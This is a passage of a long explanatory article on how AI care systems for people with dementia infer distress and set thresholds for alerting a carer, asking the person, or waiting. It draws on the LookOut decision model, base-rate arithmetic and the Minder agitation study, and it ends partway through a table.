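# When an AI caregiver should act on signs of emotional distress, ask about them, or leave them alone

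## What these systems infer and what a threshold decides

Affect detection means inferring a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice, words, movement or physiology. In care, developers use it mainly to look for distress, which is suffering such as fear, grief, pain or agitation, whether or not the person reports it. Some of these systems are chatbots or robots. Many others rely on ambient monitoring, which is continuous sensing by devices in the room or home that the person doesn't have to wear or operate. Each system has a threshold, which is the estimated probability or severity of distress at which it changes what it does.

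In a typical case, a motion sensor registers at three in the morning that a woman with dementia is out of bed and pacing between her bedroom and the hall. Her daughter is asleep in the next room. The system can act by waking the daughter, ask the mother a question through a loudspeaker, or leave her alone. If it wakes the daughter, she loses a night's sleep, and after enough needless wakings she will probably respond more slowly or not at all, a tendency known as alarm fatigue. Hearing a voice when nobody is there may calm the mother or frighten her badly. Leaving her alone is fine if she is just restless, but it is a serious failure if she is in pain and cannot say so.

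### From signal to response

Several steps lead from the woman's pacing to the alert on her daughter's phone. A device records a physical signal, such as body heat crossing an infrared detector. Software summarises the recording, for example as eleven trips between bedroom and hall since two o'clock. A model or a fixed rule uses that summary to estimate the woman's state, say a 60% chance that she is agitated (in dementia, agitation means restless, resistant or aggressive behaviour that carers read as a sign of distress). The threshold then determines how the system responds to that estimate. Anyone with a video recording could check the number of trips, but the 60% is a guess about her state of mind and is much harder to check, because researchers can usually compare it only with what a nurse or family carer noticed.

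*Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care* (Kadem, Masri and colleagues, 2025) reviews a decade of studies and shows that the hardware varies widely. Infrared detectors and door contacts show little more than which room someone is in and when they leave it. A bed mat detects heart rate, breathing and movement, and radar can detect breathing and heartbeat in the dark and through clothing. Wristbands contain an accelerometer, an optical pulse sensor and electrodes for skin conductance, which rises with sweating. They measure the body more directly than wall-mounted sensors do, but the person has to keep them on. Several studies of people with dementia report adherence of only 50 to 70%, and one group has moved the electrodes from the wristband into socks.

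Cameras can capture posture, gait and face. Some developers keep only depth images so that nobody can recognise the resident, but this also removes the face as evidence. Microphones pick up both the sound of a voice and the words. *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia* (Malioukis, Snead and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 system, DAVE, that combined the two to detect vocal events such as requests for help, which it identified with about 93% accuracy. A text chatbot has little evidence beyond the words.

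These systems often estimate emotion by cruder means than the word suggests. In another study that Malioukis and colleagues cover, a Toronto team trained a video model on 24 hours of ordinary behaviour in a dementia unit, then used it to flag whatever looked different in a further 11 hours. Such a model detects unusual movement. Treating that movement as agitation is an assumption, though a reasonable one on a ward where the two often coincide.

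Many home systems use the person's own habits as the standard. Fernandes, Rosselet Amoussou and colleagues (2025), in *Using Artificial Intelligence–Based Technologies for the Early Detection*, a review of tools that detect behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia, found four studies that defined abnormal behaviour as a departure from the participant's norm, but none stated how large the departure had to be. Without this threshold, a family reading those papers could not work out how often the device would wake them.

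Six of the twelve studies in the same review describe alerts. A French Alzheimer's unit sent them to caregivers by text message, and a South Korean project sent them to the phones of doctors and nurses. In two British home studies, a clinical team received the alert and contacted the family carer. This is a way of asking about distress, but the team asks the carer rather than the person who may be distressed.

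### Why distress is hard to infer

Adding a camera on the woman's face would help the system less than most people expect. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), the classic review, describes reading a face as a reverse inference. Many experiments measure how often angry people scowl, but someone reading a face needs the probability that a person is angry given that she is scowling. The two can be far apart, because people also scowl when they are confused or concentrating. The review covers evidence on six emotions, in adults, children, people born blind and people in small, remote societies. People do scowl in anger and frown in sadness more often than chance would predict, but the link is weak, the same face goes with several states, and results from industrialised countries do not reliably hold elsewhere. Heart rate and skin conductance also vary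 with context. The review concludes that commercial emotion-reading products detect facial movements, not emotional expressions.

Later work complicates this picture but doesn't overturn it. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) provides the best counter-evidence. It used 45,231 webcam recordings of people who watched 2,185 short videos and reported what they felt. When averaged across everyone who watched a clip, facial movements predicted average reported feeling well, with correlations of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Individual faces predicted it only modestly. One American viewer's reaction captured 14.5% of the variance in the average expression, and one Japanese viewer's captured 3.1%. A system in a bedroom has data from only one woman on one night, so it can't rely on such averages. The participants were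 also in their thirties on average and were told to use their faces expressively, and the lead authors work at Hume AI, a company that builds emotion-measuring software. Although the study is good evidence that faces carry information about feeling, it gives little support to the claim that a device can tell what an 84-year-old is feeling from her face at three in the morning.

Other recent experiments also find a partial link between faces and emotions. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) found moderately consistent expressions in photographs of actors for only three of 13 emotion categories, fear, happiness and surprise. Knowing the scenario also changed how viewers read a face. *More than just smiling* (2026) reports characteristic facial patterns for 17 of 22 positive emotions, though some patterns were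 shared between two emotions. A strict sceptic would predict fewer such patterns, but the study did not cover fear, grief or pain.

Part of the confidence in face-reading comes from the pictures psychologists used. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) reports that four sources of mostly posed photographs supplied two-thirds of face-perception studies between 2000 and 2020. An actor posing as sad may not be sad, so viewers' agreement about the pose doesn't show whether they can detect sadness. *From seeing to showing* (Lee, Hwang and Kim, September 2026) still calls it "highly contested" whether faces reliably mirror emotions.

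Age and dementia make emotion harder to read from the face. *Emotion Recognition Using Temporal Facial Skin Temperature and Eye-Opening Degree* (2025), a study of older Japanese adults, says that changes in the facial muscles and cognitive impairment both alter how older people show emotion. Software can also mistake wrinkles for a frown or a smile, and glasses hide the eye region. *Remembering past emotions* (2025) lists both problems among the limits of its own measurements. A blank face also doesn't prove that someone is calm. Lee and colleagues give the example of people with Möbius syndrome, who feel emotion but cannot move the facial muscles to show it.

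Physiological signals don't solve the problem, because skin conductance mainly tracks general arousal and does not separate one emotion from another, as *Late Fusion Model for Emotion Recognition from Facial Expressions and Biosignals* (2025), a study of autistic children, points out. Combining signals helps up to a point. Malioukis and colleagues suggest that a fast heartbeat with vigorous movement probably means exercise, while a fast heartbeat with little movement and high skin conductance looks more like psychological distress. That rule is sensible for someone sitting in an armchair, but if the woman in the hall is pacing because she is terrified, her heart is racing and she is moving a lot, so the rule classes her as exercising.

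Pacing is a very ambiguous sign. *Multimodal Detection of Agitation in People With Dementia in Clinical Settings* (2025) lists it among agitated behaviours, alongside shouting and throwing things, and treats all of them as likely expressions of an unmet need. Research by Cohen-Mansfield, summarised by Malioukis and colleagues, linked complaints and cries to pain, discomfort and loneliness, and restless but non-aggressive movement to boredom. Boredom is therefore a fair first guess about the woman in the hall, but the link is a tendency across many people, and she might be looking for a toilet, afraid of a shadow, or a retired night nurse doing her rounds. Better sensors can describe the pacing more exactly. Researchers using body-worn sensors found that people who wander turn more often and more quickly than people who do not, but the number of turns does not reveal why she is walking.

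The opposite error, missing real distress, gets less attention. Fernandes and colleagues note that detection studies concentrate on agitation and aggression, which disrupt care and produce measurable signs, while anxiety, low mood and apathy are harder to detect. A motion sensor, for example, cannot register fear in a woman who is lying still.

### Three questions inside one alert

An alert on the daughter's phone combines three questions that need different evidence: whether her mother is distressed, whether the distress needs a response, and whether the alert would help.

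These questions often have different answers. The mother may be pacing contentedly. She may be upset by a dream but asleep again in ten minutes, so that she was distressed but nobody needed to get up. Or she may be in real pain, in which case someone should come, and a recorded voice telling her to go back to bed would only add confusion. Checking whether she is distressed requires comparing the system's inference with her own account or a good observer's. Deciding whether the distress needs a response requires knowing what tends to happen if nobody comes. Finding out whether waking the daughter helps requires a trial in which some nights or some households go without the alert. Most studies in this field address only whether she is distressed, and they usually measure agitation instead.

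This affects how to count mistakes. For the people who live with the system, a false alarm is a response to distress that was absent or needed no response, and a missed case is distress that needed a response and got none. A researcher validating an agitation detector counts an alert as a true positive if the mother was pacing and the nurse marked "agitated". If she needed no response, the people who live with the system would count the same alert as a false alarm.

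Asking her can replace a guess with an answer, but only as far as she can understand the question and reply. Capacity, the legal and practical ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision, varies with the decision. A woman may be able to tell a voice in the hall that she wants the light on, but unable to weigh whether a company should monitor her nights for the next year. Vilor-Tejedor, van Vorstenbosch and Evans (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in dementia care*, add that people with dementia may come to depend on others to interpret and act on an algorithm's output, which is roughly the daughter's role at three in the morning.

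### Sensitivity, specificity and the base rate

Four quantities describe how often a system goes wrong. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people or periods it checks. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of alerts that are correct, and it follows from the other three:

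PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The numerator counts correct alerts, and the denominator counts all alerts, correct and false. Machine-learning papers usually call sensitivity "recall" and PPV "precision". The probability of anger given a scowl, which Barrett and colleagues want to know, is the PPV of a scowl as a test for anger.

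The PPV depends heavily on the base rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the mother is distressed and needs someone one night a month, and the system has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Over 30 nights it will produce on average 0.9 correct alerts and 2.9 false ones, because 10% of the 29 good nights also set it off. The PPV is 0.9 / 3.8, or about 24%. The daughter gets up nearly four times a month, and about three of those are false alarms. If her mother had 15 bad nights a month, 90% of the same system's alerts would be correct.

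The base rate also depends on the length of the period being assessed. Nearly half of people with dementia have symptoms of agitation in a given month, and about 30% of those living at home do, according to figures that Malioukis and colleagues cite. A system that sorts people month by month therefore works with a high base rate, while one that checks every minute works with a low one. If the mother's single bad night contains 20 minutes of distress, and the system checks every minute of 30 eight-hour nights at the same 90% rates, about 99 in 100 of the minutes it flags will be wrong. Sensible developers merge neighbouring minutes or wait for several flags in a row, but the resulting delay becomes part of the threshold.

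Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more bad nights. Suppose a stricter setting brings sensitivity down to 70% and specificity up to 98%. The daughter now gets up about 1.3 times a month, and more than half of those alerts are right, but the system misses three bad nights in ten. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a missed bad night harms the mother compared with how much broken sleep harms the daughter, and data about the sensor can't answer that. These figures also leave out the surveillance burden, meaning the loss of privacy and changes in behaviour that come from being watched, which affects the mother even on quiet nights.

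Published results often omit the numbers needed for this reasoning. Fernandes and colleagues tabulate the performance of eight models, but three have only an "area under the curve", which measures how well a model separates cases from non-cases across all possible thresholds. This is a fair way to compare models, but it doesn't give the error rate at the one threshold a household would use. Accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct, can be even more misleading. Researchers using home sensor data reported 98.6% accuracy in forecasting agitation, with a recall of 84.8%. The recall is more informative because, where agitation is rare, a model that never raised an alert would also have very high accuracy.

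Small samples also make the results look better than they are. A model built and tested on a single South Korean patient has perfect precision and recall in the same table. A British model developed with home data from 46 people caught 79% of agitation episodes with a precision of 27%. The British figures are probably a better guide to what a family should expect.

### How little testing has reached daily care

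Researchers have built many of these systems but tested few of them for long. Kadem and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, selected from 1,339 records, of which 22 took place in homes, 15 in institutions and 11 across both. Most of the validated systems had fewer than 20 participants. The typical study was a small feasibility trial lasting weeks or months, in a rich country, with mostly white participants. Fernandes and colleagues found only 12 studies on early detection of behavioural symptoms, three of which followed one person each and one of which was a randomised trial. Malioukis and colleagues found 13 studies on sensing agitation. All three reviews count studies, not installed devices, so they don't show how many bedrooms now have such a sensor.

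Malioukis and colleagues write that wearable sensors with personalised models allow reliable detection of agitation, though they grant that the research is at an early stage. Fernandes and colleagues also report good detection in most of their studies, but hold that clinical efficacy has yet to be demonstrated. This more cautious conclusion fits the evidence better, since several of the studies Malioukis and colleagues rely on had between eight and 20 participants, and detecting agitation is not the same as relieving it.

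Studies that measured outcomes have had uneven results, and most looked at outcomes other than distress. Kadem and colleagues cite a nursing-home system that reportedly cut falls by 71%, and a study in which people with dementia who had assistive technology lived independently no longer than those with a basic pendant alarm. Falls are easier to target than distress because they are visible, they nearly always need a response, and the right response is fairly obvious.

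How people respond to alerts is the least studied part of the process. Vilor-Tejedor and colleagues report that research with patients, families and clinicians has found problems that developers had not fully foreseen, including anxiety after false alerts and uncertainty about who is clinically responsible once an alert arrives. Nurses appeared more often than any other professionals in the studies Fernandes and colleagues reviewed, but none of those studies described how nurses interpret an alert or what they do next.

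## LookOut: how a program can weigh acting, asking and waiting

A designer can choose a threshold by estimating how much harm each kind of mistake does and making the system take the option with the least expected harm. A classic example is LookOut, an assistant for the email program Outlook, which Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described in his 1999 paper *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*. Like the device in the hall, LookOut could act, ask, or leave the user alone.

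### The email assistant

When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier to estimate the probability that they would want to see the calendar or schedule an appointment. Horvitz first trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If the probability was high, the program opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment. If it was in the middle range, the program asked first. In one mode, it did this through an animated character that spoke and listened for replies such as "yes" or "go away". If the probability was low, the program did nothing, but the user could still start it by clicking an icon.

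If the user didn't answer its question, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and vanished. It waited longer when the estimated probability was higher, or when the user made a thinking noise such as "hmmm". Horvitz had found that people spent longer reading long messages before they would accept help with them, so the longer the message, the longer LookOut waited before offering help.

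Users could change LookOut's estimates of how good or bad each outcome was, or set the two thresholds themselves. This let the people who suffered from the program's mistakes decide how often it made each kind.

### Deriving the two thresholds

It is easiest to begin with the choice between acting and doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants help. There are four possible outcomes, since the user either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Horvitz gives each outcome a utility, which is a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is. The expected utility of acting is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

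EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formula for doing nothing has the same form. On a graph against p, both are straight lines. Doing nothing is better when p is 0, acting is better when p is 1, and the lines cross once in between. Setting the two formulas equal and solving for p gives the threshold:

p* = H / (H + B)

H is the harm of acting when the user doesn't want help, and B is the benefit of acting when the user does, each compared with doing nothing. An unwanted calendar is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so H is larger and the threshold rises. Someone in a hurry loses more if the program does nothing, so B is larger and the threshold falls.

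Asking adds a third line to the graph. A needless question usually does less harm than a needless action, but if the user wants help, asking first is slower than helping. If questions cause little enough harm and delay, asking is the best choice over a middle range of p. Asking becomes better than doing nothing at the lower threshold, and acting becomes better than asking at the upper one. The formula for p* gives each threshold when H and B are defined for the two options being compared.

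Pauker and Kassirer (1980) had already described the same pair of thresholds for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. They showed that a doctor should withhold treatment when the probability of disease is low enough, treat without testing when it is high enough, and test only when it falls between the two.

### The same sums at three in the morning

Invented numbers can illustrate how this would work for the woman in the hall. Here p is the probability that she is distressed and needs help, and the table gives penalties, so lower is better.

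| Response | Cost if she needs help | Cost if she doesn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 10 | 0 | 10p |
| Ask her | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 + p |
| Act (wake the daughter) | 0 | 2 | 2(1 − p) |

A question always costs 0.5, because it disturbs her. It costs a further 1 if she needs help, because help then comes later.

Leaving the mother alone and asking her are equally bad when 10p = 0.5 + p, which gives p = 5.6%. Asking her and waking the daughter are equally bad when 0.5 + p = 2(1 − p), which gives p = 50%. So the system should leave the mother alone below 5.6%, ask her between 5.6% and 50%, and wake the daughter above 50%. Without a loudspeaker the system can't ask, so it should wake the daughter when p is above 16.7%, the point where 10p = 2(1 − p). Adding the loudspeaker saves the daughter from many wakings, but the mother then hears a voice on nights when the system would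 otherwise have stayed silent.

The middle range, where the system asks, exists only because the penalty for asking is small. If the voice frightens her and the fixed penalty rises from 0.5 to 1.5, both thresholds move to 16.7% and the middle range disappears. Unless developers test how residents react to the loudspeaker, they can't know whether the system should ask at all.

### What an answer is worth

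The table's figure for asking is optimistic. It is right only if asking a distressed woman always gets her help, just a little late, and real answers are less reliable than that. Suppose p is 30%, and that 40% of distressed people and 95% of others say "I'm fine". In 1,000 such nights, she says it on 120 of the 300 when she is distressed and 665 of the 700 when she isn't. She is distressed on 120 of those 785 nights, so "I'm fine" lowers p to about 15%. Any other answer raises it to about 84%, because she is distressed on 180 of the remaining 215 nights.

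At 84% the system should clearly wake the daughter, but the choice is much closer at 15%. If the system can't ask again, the threshold is 16.7%, so it should leave the mother alone. But if 45% of distressed people say they are fine, instead of 40%, p rises to 16.9% and the system should wake the daughter. Probably no developer knows this share to within five percentage points.

An answer is worth the amount by which it lowers the expected loss from what happens next. If the system doesn't ask at 30%, its best choice is to wake the daughter, with an expected loss of 1.4. If it asks and follows the answer, it neglects the mother on 120 nights in 1,000 and wakes the daughter needlessly on 35, for an average loss of 1.27. The answer lowers the loss by 0.13, but asking adds at least 0.5, so the system shouldn't ask at 30%. With answers this unreliable, the range in which asking is worthwhile shrinks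 to roughly 11% to 22%.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of programs that offer help unprompted, gives the general rule that a question has no positive value as information if the answer can't change what the program believes, what it may do or how well its options would turn out. Such a question may still be polite or comforting.

A question is worth more when its answers are more accurate. *Agreement between a single-item measure of anxiety and depression* tested one question about depression in people with cancer. It picked up 63% of the people whom a longer questionnaire identified as possibly depressed, and cleared 84% of the others. Two standard questions about low mood and loss of interest over the past month are better at ruling depression out. In a meta-analysis that *The Mental Health–Acute Coronary Syndrome Continuum* describes, they picked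 up 95% of people with depression and cleared 65% of those without it. If a question about tonight's distress performed that well, its answer would be worth 0.76 in the example, roughly enough to offset the burden of asking. But it might not, because a month of low mood is different from fear at three in the morning.

How she answers also carries information. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that doctors who reduce a graded test result to positive or negative underestimate the value of testing. Similarly, a system that records only "fine" or "not fine" loses the difference between a brisk reply and a tearful one.

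### Why asking again adds less

After one "I'm fine", p is 15%, which is still in the table's range for asking, so a simple program would ask again. If each answer were independent evidence, a second "I'm fine" would lower p to 7% and a third to 3%, and the program could then leave her alone.

The answers aren't independent, though. Whatever made her hide her distress the first time, such as pride, confusion or not wanting to wake her daughter, is still there a minute later. Suppose, of people who have said "I'm fine" once, 90% of those who are distressed and 98% of those who aren't will say it again. The second answer then lowers p only from 15.3% to 14.2%, and she has to put up with another question.

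There is good evidence that people conceal distress. An older person in *Developing a community-based psycho-social intervention with older people and third sector workers* said of depression, "you put on a smile and everybody thinks you're fine". Some of the psychiatric patients in *Deterioration in mental health* hid their symptoms partly because they didn't want their families to ask so many questions, so frequent asking could make the answers less reliable. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* found that suicidal thoughts had a pooled sensitivity of only 41% for later suicide, and 22% outside psychiatric populations. Some of the people who died without having reported such thoughts probably had none when asked, but the result is still a reason not to treat a denial as proof that someone is safe.

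People who deny one sign of distress also tend to deny others. *Pediatric Suicide Attempt Non-Disclosure* examined more than 23,000 hospital encounters and found 74 in which young patients denied a suicide attempt they had previously disclosed. In those encounters, the patients were also more likely to deny recent suicidal thoughts than on the visits when they had disclosed the attempt. A different kind of evidence would therefore help more than repeating the question. If the woman in the hall goes back to bed within ten minutes, that is probably better evidence than a third "I'm fine".

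### When to interrupt

The system gets that evidence by waiting. Tang and colleagues point out that the value of staying silent includes the chance to watch for longer and step in later. The penalty of 10 in the example is for neglecting her all night, and the penalty for waiting another ten minutes would normally be far smaller.

Research on interruptions mostly concerns people who are busy. *When2Talk* (2026), a paper on in-car assistants, summarises experiments in which interruptions during an activity caused more errors, annoyance and anxiety than interruptions between activities. People also disagree about what counts as a good moment. *When Should AI Chime In?* (2026) tests programs on unscripted group chats, using the participants' judgements of when a contribution should come. It accepts more than one moment as right and treats lasting disagreement between participants as a real difference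 in preference.

The most relevant experiment on health prompts, reported in *A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (Elmer, Wolf and colleagues, 2025), compared four rules for whether to prompt people to contact a friend or relative. The 25 participants, who were looking for psychotherapy, received six short phone surveys a day. After each survey, software chose one of the rules at random. The first sent the prompt if the person rated negative feelings, stress, loneliness or rumination at 5 or more out of 7. The second sent it if the rating exceeded a limit based on that person's own usual level. The third sent it if the person agreed that talking to someone would help right now, and the fourth never sent it.

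The question about need produced 46 prompts, compared with 221 for the fixed cut-off and 110 for the personal limit. Participants rated those 46 prompts as better timed and sought support after 43% of them, compared with 23% and 22% for the two distress rules. This suggests that a system should ask whether someone wants help as well as how bad they feel. However, the prompts did not significantly reduce distress compared with similar moments when the software withheld them. The participants were also 35 years old on average and could fill in a phone survey, which many people with dementia cannot do.

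*Effectiveness of 2 Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions for Reducing Stress* (Schwerdtfeger, Tatschl and Rominger, 2025) reports two trials in which sensor-based timing had mixed results. The 110 participants, mostly students, wore a heart sensor that triggered a one-minute breathing or attention exercise when the variation in the time between their heartbeats stayed lower than their movement would explain. The software also prompted them at random times. Heart measures improved more after triggered prompts than after random ones, but felt stress fell by about as much after either, so the sensor-based timing apparently didn't help people feel calmer. Neither trial included prompts without an exercise, so part of the fall in stress may have come from pausing to answer.

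Two recent systems for older adults rely on asking. *Toward a Smartphone-Based and Conversational Agent–Delivered Just-in-Time Adaptive Holistic Lifestyle Intervention* describes an agent for people with cognitive decline that first checks whether there is something to help with, then whether the person feels able and willing, and only then suggests an activity such as a walk. The two-week test didn't measure long-term effects. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) describes a voice assistant that asks about mood and anxiety in check-in sessions. Its safeguards for talk of self-harm emphasise "non-escalation", clear limits and a return to the session's goals. If no person acts on the answers either, the check-in may provide good company, but by Tang and colleagues' rule its questions have little value as information.

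### Thresholds need trustworthy probabilities

This arithmetic depends on p being right. A system's probabilities are calibrated if she needs help on about 30% of the nights to which it gives a 30% probability.

Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show what can go wrong without calibration. Their assistant estimates both the probability that a user needs help and the probability that the user will accept it. It speaks only if the probability of acceptance is above this threshold:

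cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + probability of need × cost of a miss)

On 233 test sequences from coding, writing and daily life, about 23% of the full system's offers of help were false alarms, compared with 52% for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Both caught at least 98% of the moments when help was needed. Three language models classified the offers as right or wrong, and their labels matched the consensus of human volunteers 89% of the time.

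The team then tried different thresholds without the rest of the system. A plain 50% cut-off scored 81% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A threshold computed from the harm of each kind of error scored 47%, and one that also used the estimated need scored 70%. Fu and colleagues found that the plain cut-off works better when the estimates of need are uncalibrated. A family that carefully works out how harmful each error would be could therefore get worse alerts than the default setting gives.

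An AI caregiver is also harder to calibrate than LookOut. LookOut could learn from the times it did nothing, because a user who wanted the calendar would open it by hand. But if a caregiver system leaves a woman in pain alone, she may do nothing that reveals the mistake. Tang and colleagues warn about this missing feedback. They also warn against treating acceptance as the goal, because a system that learns from accepted offers may overlook people who would have benefited. Someone who habitually hides distress will turn down help she needs.

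### When she can't answer

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011) criticises LookOut's model for leaving out the possibility that no timely answer comes. When a user doesn't answer, an email program can politely apologise and withdraw. In the hall, silence could mean that the mother is asleep in a chair, hard of hearing, or too frightened or confused to speak. If distressed and contented people are equally likely to stay silent, her silence is no evidence either way, and the system must again choose between 10p and 2(1 − p).

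The same paper shows that Horvitz's simple choice no longer works when the harm from waiting grows quickly. A care system therefore needs a deadline after which it stops waiting for a reply and decides whether to wake someone. As dementia progresses, a person's answers become less informative and a strange voice may frighten them more, so asking makes sense in fewer situations.

### How small costs add up

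The rule can make the system ask many questions, even if each one seems to do little harm. Suppose p, the probability that she needs help, is 6% every night. The expected harm is 0.56 if the system asks and 0.60 if it leaves her alone, so it asks. After 180 nights it has asked 180 questions, about 11 of them on nights when she needed help. Asking has reduced the total expected harm by 7.2, which is less than the harm of one missed night. If she comes to dread the voice even slightly, so that the harm of each question rises from 0.5 to 0.55, asking does more expected harm than leaving her alone.

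Tang and colleagues deal with this by limiting the total of each kind of burden over time. Researchers running trials often use simpler limits. Elmer and colleagues allowed two prompts a day, which blocked 76 others, and Schwerdtfeger and colleagues allowed one sensor-triggered prompt an hour. *Proactive AI* (2026) requires quiet hours, a cap on how often the program makes contact, and a way for the user to cancel planned contact. Quiet hours would rule out any question at three in the morning, so the family would still have to choose a threshold for waking the daughter.

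### Whose costs count, and whether dignity has a price

In LookOut, the benefits and burdens fell on the same person. In the hall, the mother suffers if the system misses her distress, while the daughter loses sleep over false alarms. The table adds their losses together as if they belonged to one person. Doubling the weight given to the daughter's sleep raises the threshold between asking and waking her from 50% to 70%. If her sleep is given no weight, the system should wake her every night.

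A deeper objection is that some of these losses have no common measure. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good, a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. Boot's *Problems of Incommensurability* argues that in many cases this prevents anyone from giving competing values definite weights. Joseph Raz went further and held that refusing to trade a friend for money is part of what friendship is. One could similarly argue that a daughter who would put a price on her mother's dignity misunderstands it. Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* disputes Raz's view.

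Governments have faced this problem. Bayefsky's *Dignity as a Value in Agency Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes a 2011 order by President Obama that allowed US agencies to consider "human dignity" when weighing a rule's costs and benefits. Bayefsky argues against converting dignity into money but recognises the appeal of making officials give a figure. The US Justice Department took a middle course in a rule on accessible toilets, which Corada reproduces. It divided one requirement's annual cost of $32.6 million by 677 million uses. The requirement would break even if disabled people valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under five cents a visit.

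A break-even figure lets people judge whether dignity is worth at least a certain amount, which is easier than deciding exactly what it is worth. In the care example, the family would judge whether the harm to the mother from hearing a voice in the night is 1.5 or more, in which case the system should never ask. The people making that judgement may still be biased. LPE Project's *The Limits of the Cost-Benefit Worldview* praises the officials who recognised the dignity of an accessible toilet, but questions how far government analysts share society's general preference for the able-bodied.

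Defenders of the framework reply that nobody can set a threshold without judging how bad each outcome is. Horvitz pointed out in 1999 that a threshold someone picks directly still implies a set of utilities. The relative harm it implies is easy to calculate. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* gives the example of a man who would have a biopsy if his risk of prostate cancer were 20% or more. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that a 5% threshold implies a ratio of 19 to one. Setting a bedroom alarm to go off at 50%, with no option to ask, means treating a night of neglected distress as no worse than a needless waking, which few families would agree to if asked.

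This reply gives a convincing reason to state openly how much weight each mistake gets, but it doesn't show that the weights are right or that anyone chose them. A manufacturer may have picked 50% because it was the software's default. Not every moral concern has to be given a weight, either. Tang and colleagues treat permission as a limit that no expected benefit can outweigh. A family can forbid a camera in the bathroom whatever the value of p, and still argue about whether a missed night is five or twenty times as bad as a needless waking.

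## Minder: sorting weeks of agitation into green, amber and red

Minder is an English study that monitors people with dementia in their own homes. Its researchers built a tool that estimates whether a person was agitated during the past week and colours that week green, amber or red. Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues (2025) give the cut-offs between the colours and the rule that produced them in *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes*. From these, a reader can calculate how much weight the cut-offs give a missed case relative to a false alarm.

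The tool covers eight days at a time, so it would not help the woman pacing the hall at three in the morning. Her daughter would hear about the pacing, if at all, when a nurse rang some days later. By contrast, agitation sensors on wards alert staff who are already in the building.

### What the sensors record

Minder recruited 127 people over 50 with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, all current or former patients of a psychiatric unit. The agitation study used data from 63 of them, 41 men and 22 women, of whom 52 were white. Their data covered a combined 32,896 days of monitoring between December 2020 and March 2023.

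Infrared sensors recorded movement, light and temperature in each room. A mat under the mattress recorded heart rate, breathing and time awake in bed, and other sensors recorded the use of doors and kitchen appliances. The researchers added weather data for Surrey, where most participants lived. From these data they derived 114 weekly measures and kept the 20 that contributed most to the model's estimates. They expressed each measure as a difference from the participant's own average, since a restless night for one person may be normal for another.

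Slow breathing at night, more time awake in bed, unusual indoor light and low indoor temperatures were among the strongest signs of agitation. *An Interpretable Machine Learning Tool for In-Home Screening of Agitation Episodes*, a 2024 preprint of the work, also lists outdoor visibility, the UV index and the time of sunset among the 20. These are much the same for everyone in Surrey, so murky weather can raise a person's score when nothing about them has changed.

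The motion sensors also can't distinguish between people, which is a problem because 49 of the 63 participants lived with someone else. Bafaloukou and colleagues assumed that carers keep steady routines, so comparing each household with its own past would cancel out the carers' movements. That probably works in most weeks, but not in one when the carer has flu and is up all night.

### How a phone call became a label

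Each week, research staff asked the participant, the carer or both about the past week. They marked the week as agitated if the participant had been more restless or irritable, had resisted care, or had been verbally or physically aggressive. They marked it as calm only if their notes confirmed that none of this had happened, which excluded weeks that nobody could report on. A second review checked the labels against the notes.

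This produced 512 labelled weeks, 242 with agitation and 270 without. Each label covers the preceding week plus the day of the call, so together they cover at most 4,096 days, about an eighth of the total. The 47% share of agitated weeks applies to this selection and is a poor guide to how often people with dementia are agitated.

A model trained on these labels learns to predict what a carer would report. If the daughter sleeps through a bad night and reports a calm week, a model that detected the bad night is marked wrong. Bafaloukou and colleagues acknowledge that carers' recollections may be inaccurate or incomplete. Staff asked about anxiety and depression in the same calls, but the tool uses only the answers about agitation, so it can miss quieter distress, as most of these systems do.

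### From two answers to three colours

The team compared seven kinds of model and chose LightGBM, which builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. They tested it in ten rounds, always on people whose data it had not seen in training. When classifying each week as agitated or calm, it correctly identified 71.3% of agitated weeks and 75.3% of calm ones. The calm-week figure, called specificity, varied between rounds with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so results could be quite different in a new group of households.

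The three-colour version uses two cut-offs, which averaged 32.25% and 78.14% across the ten rounds. A week was green if its estimated probability of agitation was below the lower cut-off, red if it was above the higher one, and amber in between. Bafaloukou and colleagues report that the three-colour version raised sensitivity to 76.4% and specificity to 90.3%.

They calculated those two figures only on red and green weeks, leaving out the amber weeks, where the model's predictions were least certain. The figures are informative, but someone still has to decide what to do about the amber weeks.

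When choosing the cut-offs, the team required red weeks to make up between 15% and 25% of the total. If 47% of weeks are agitated and 25% are red, a service that responded only to red would catch at most 53% of the agitated weeks, well short of 76%, even if every red alert were right.

An invented set of 100 weeks, consistent with the published figures, shows where the rest would go:

| | Red | Amber | Green | Total |
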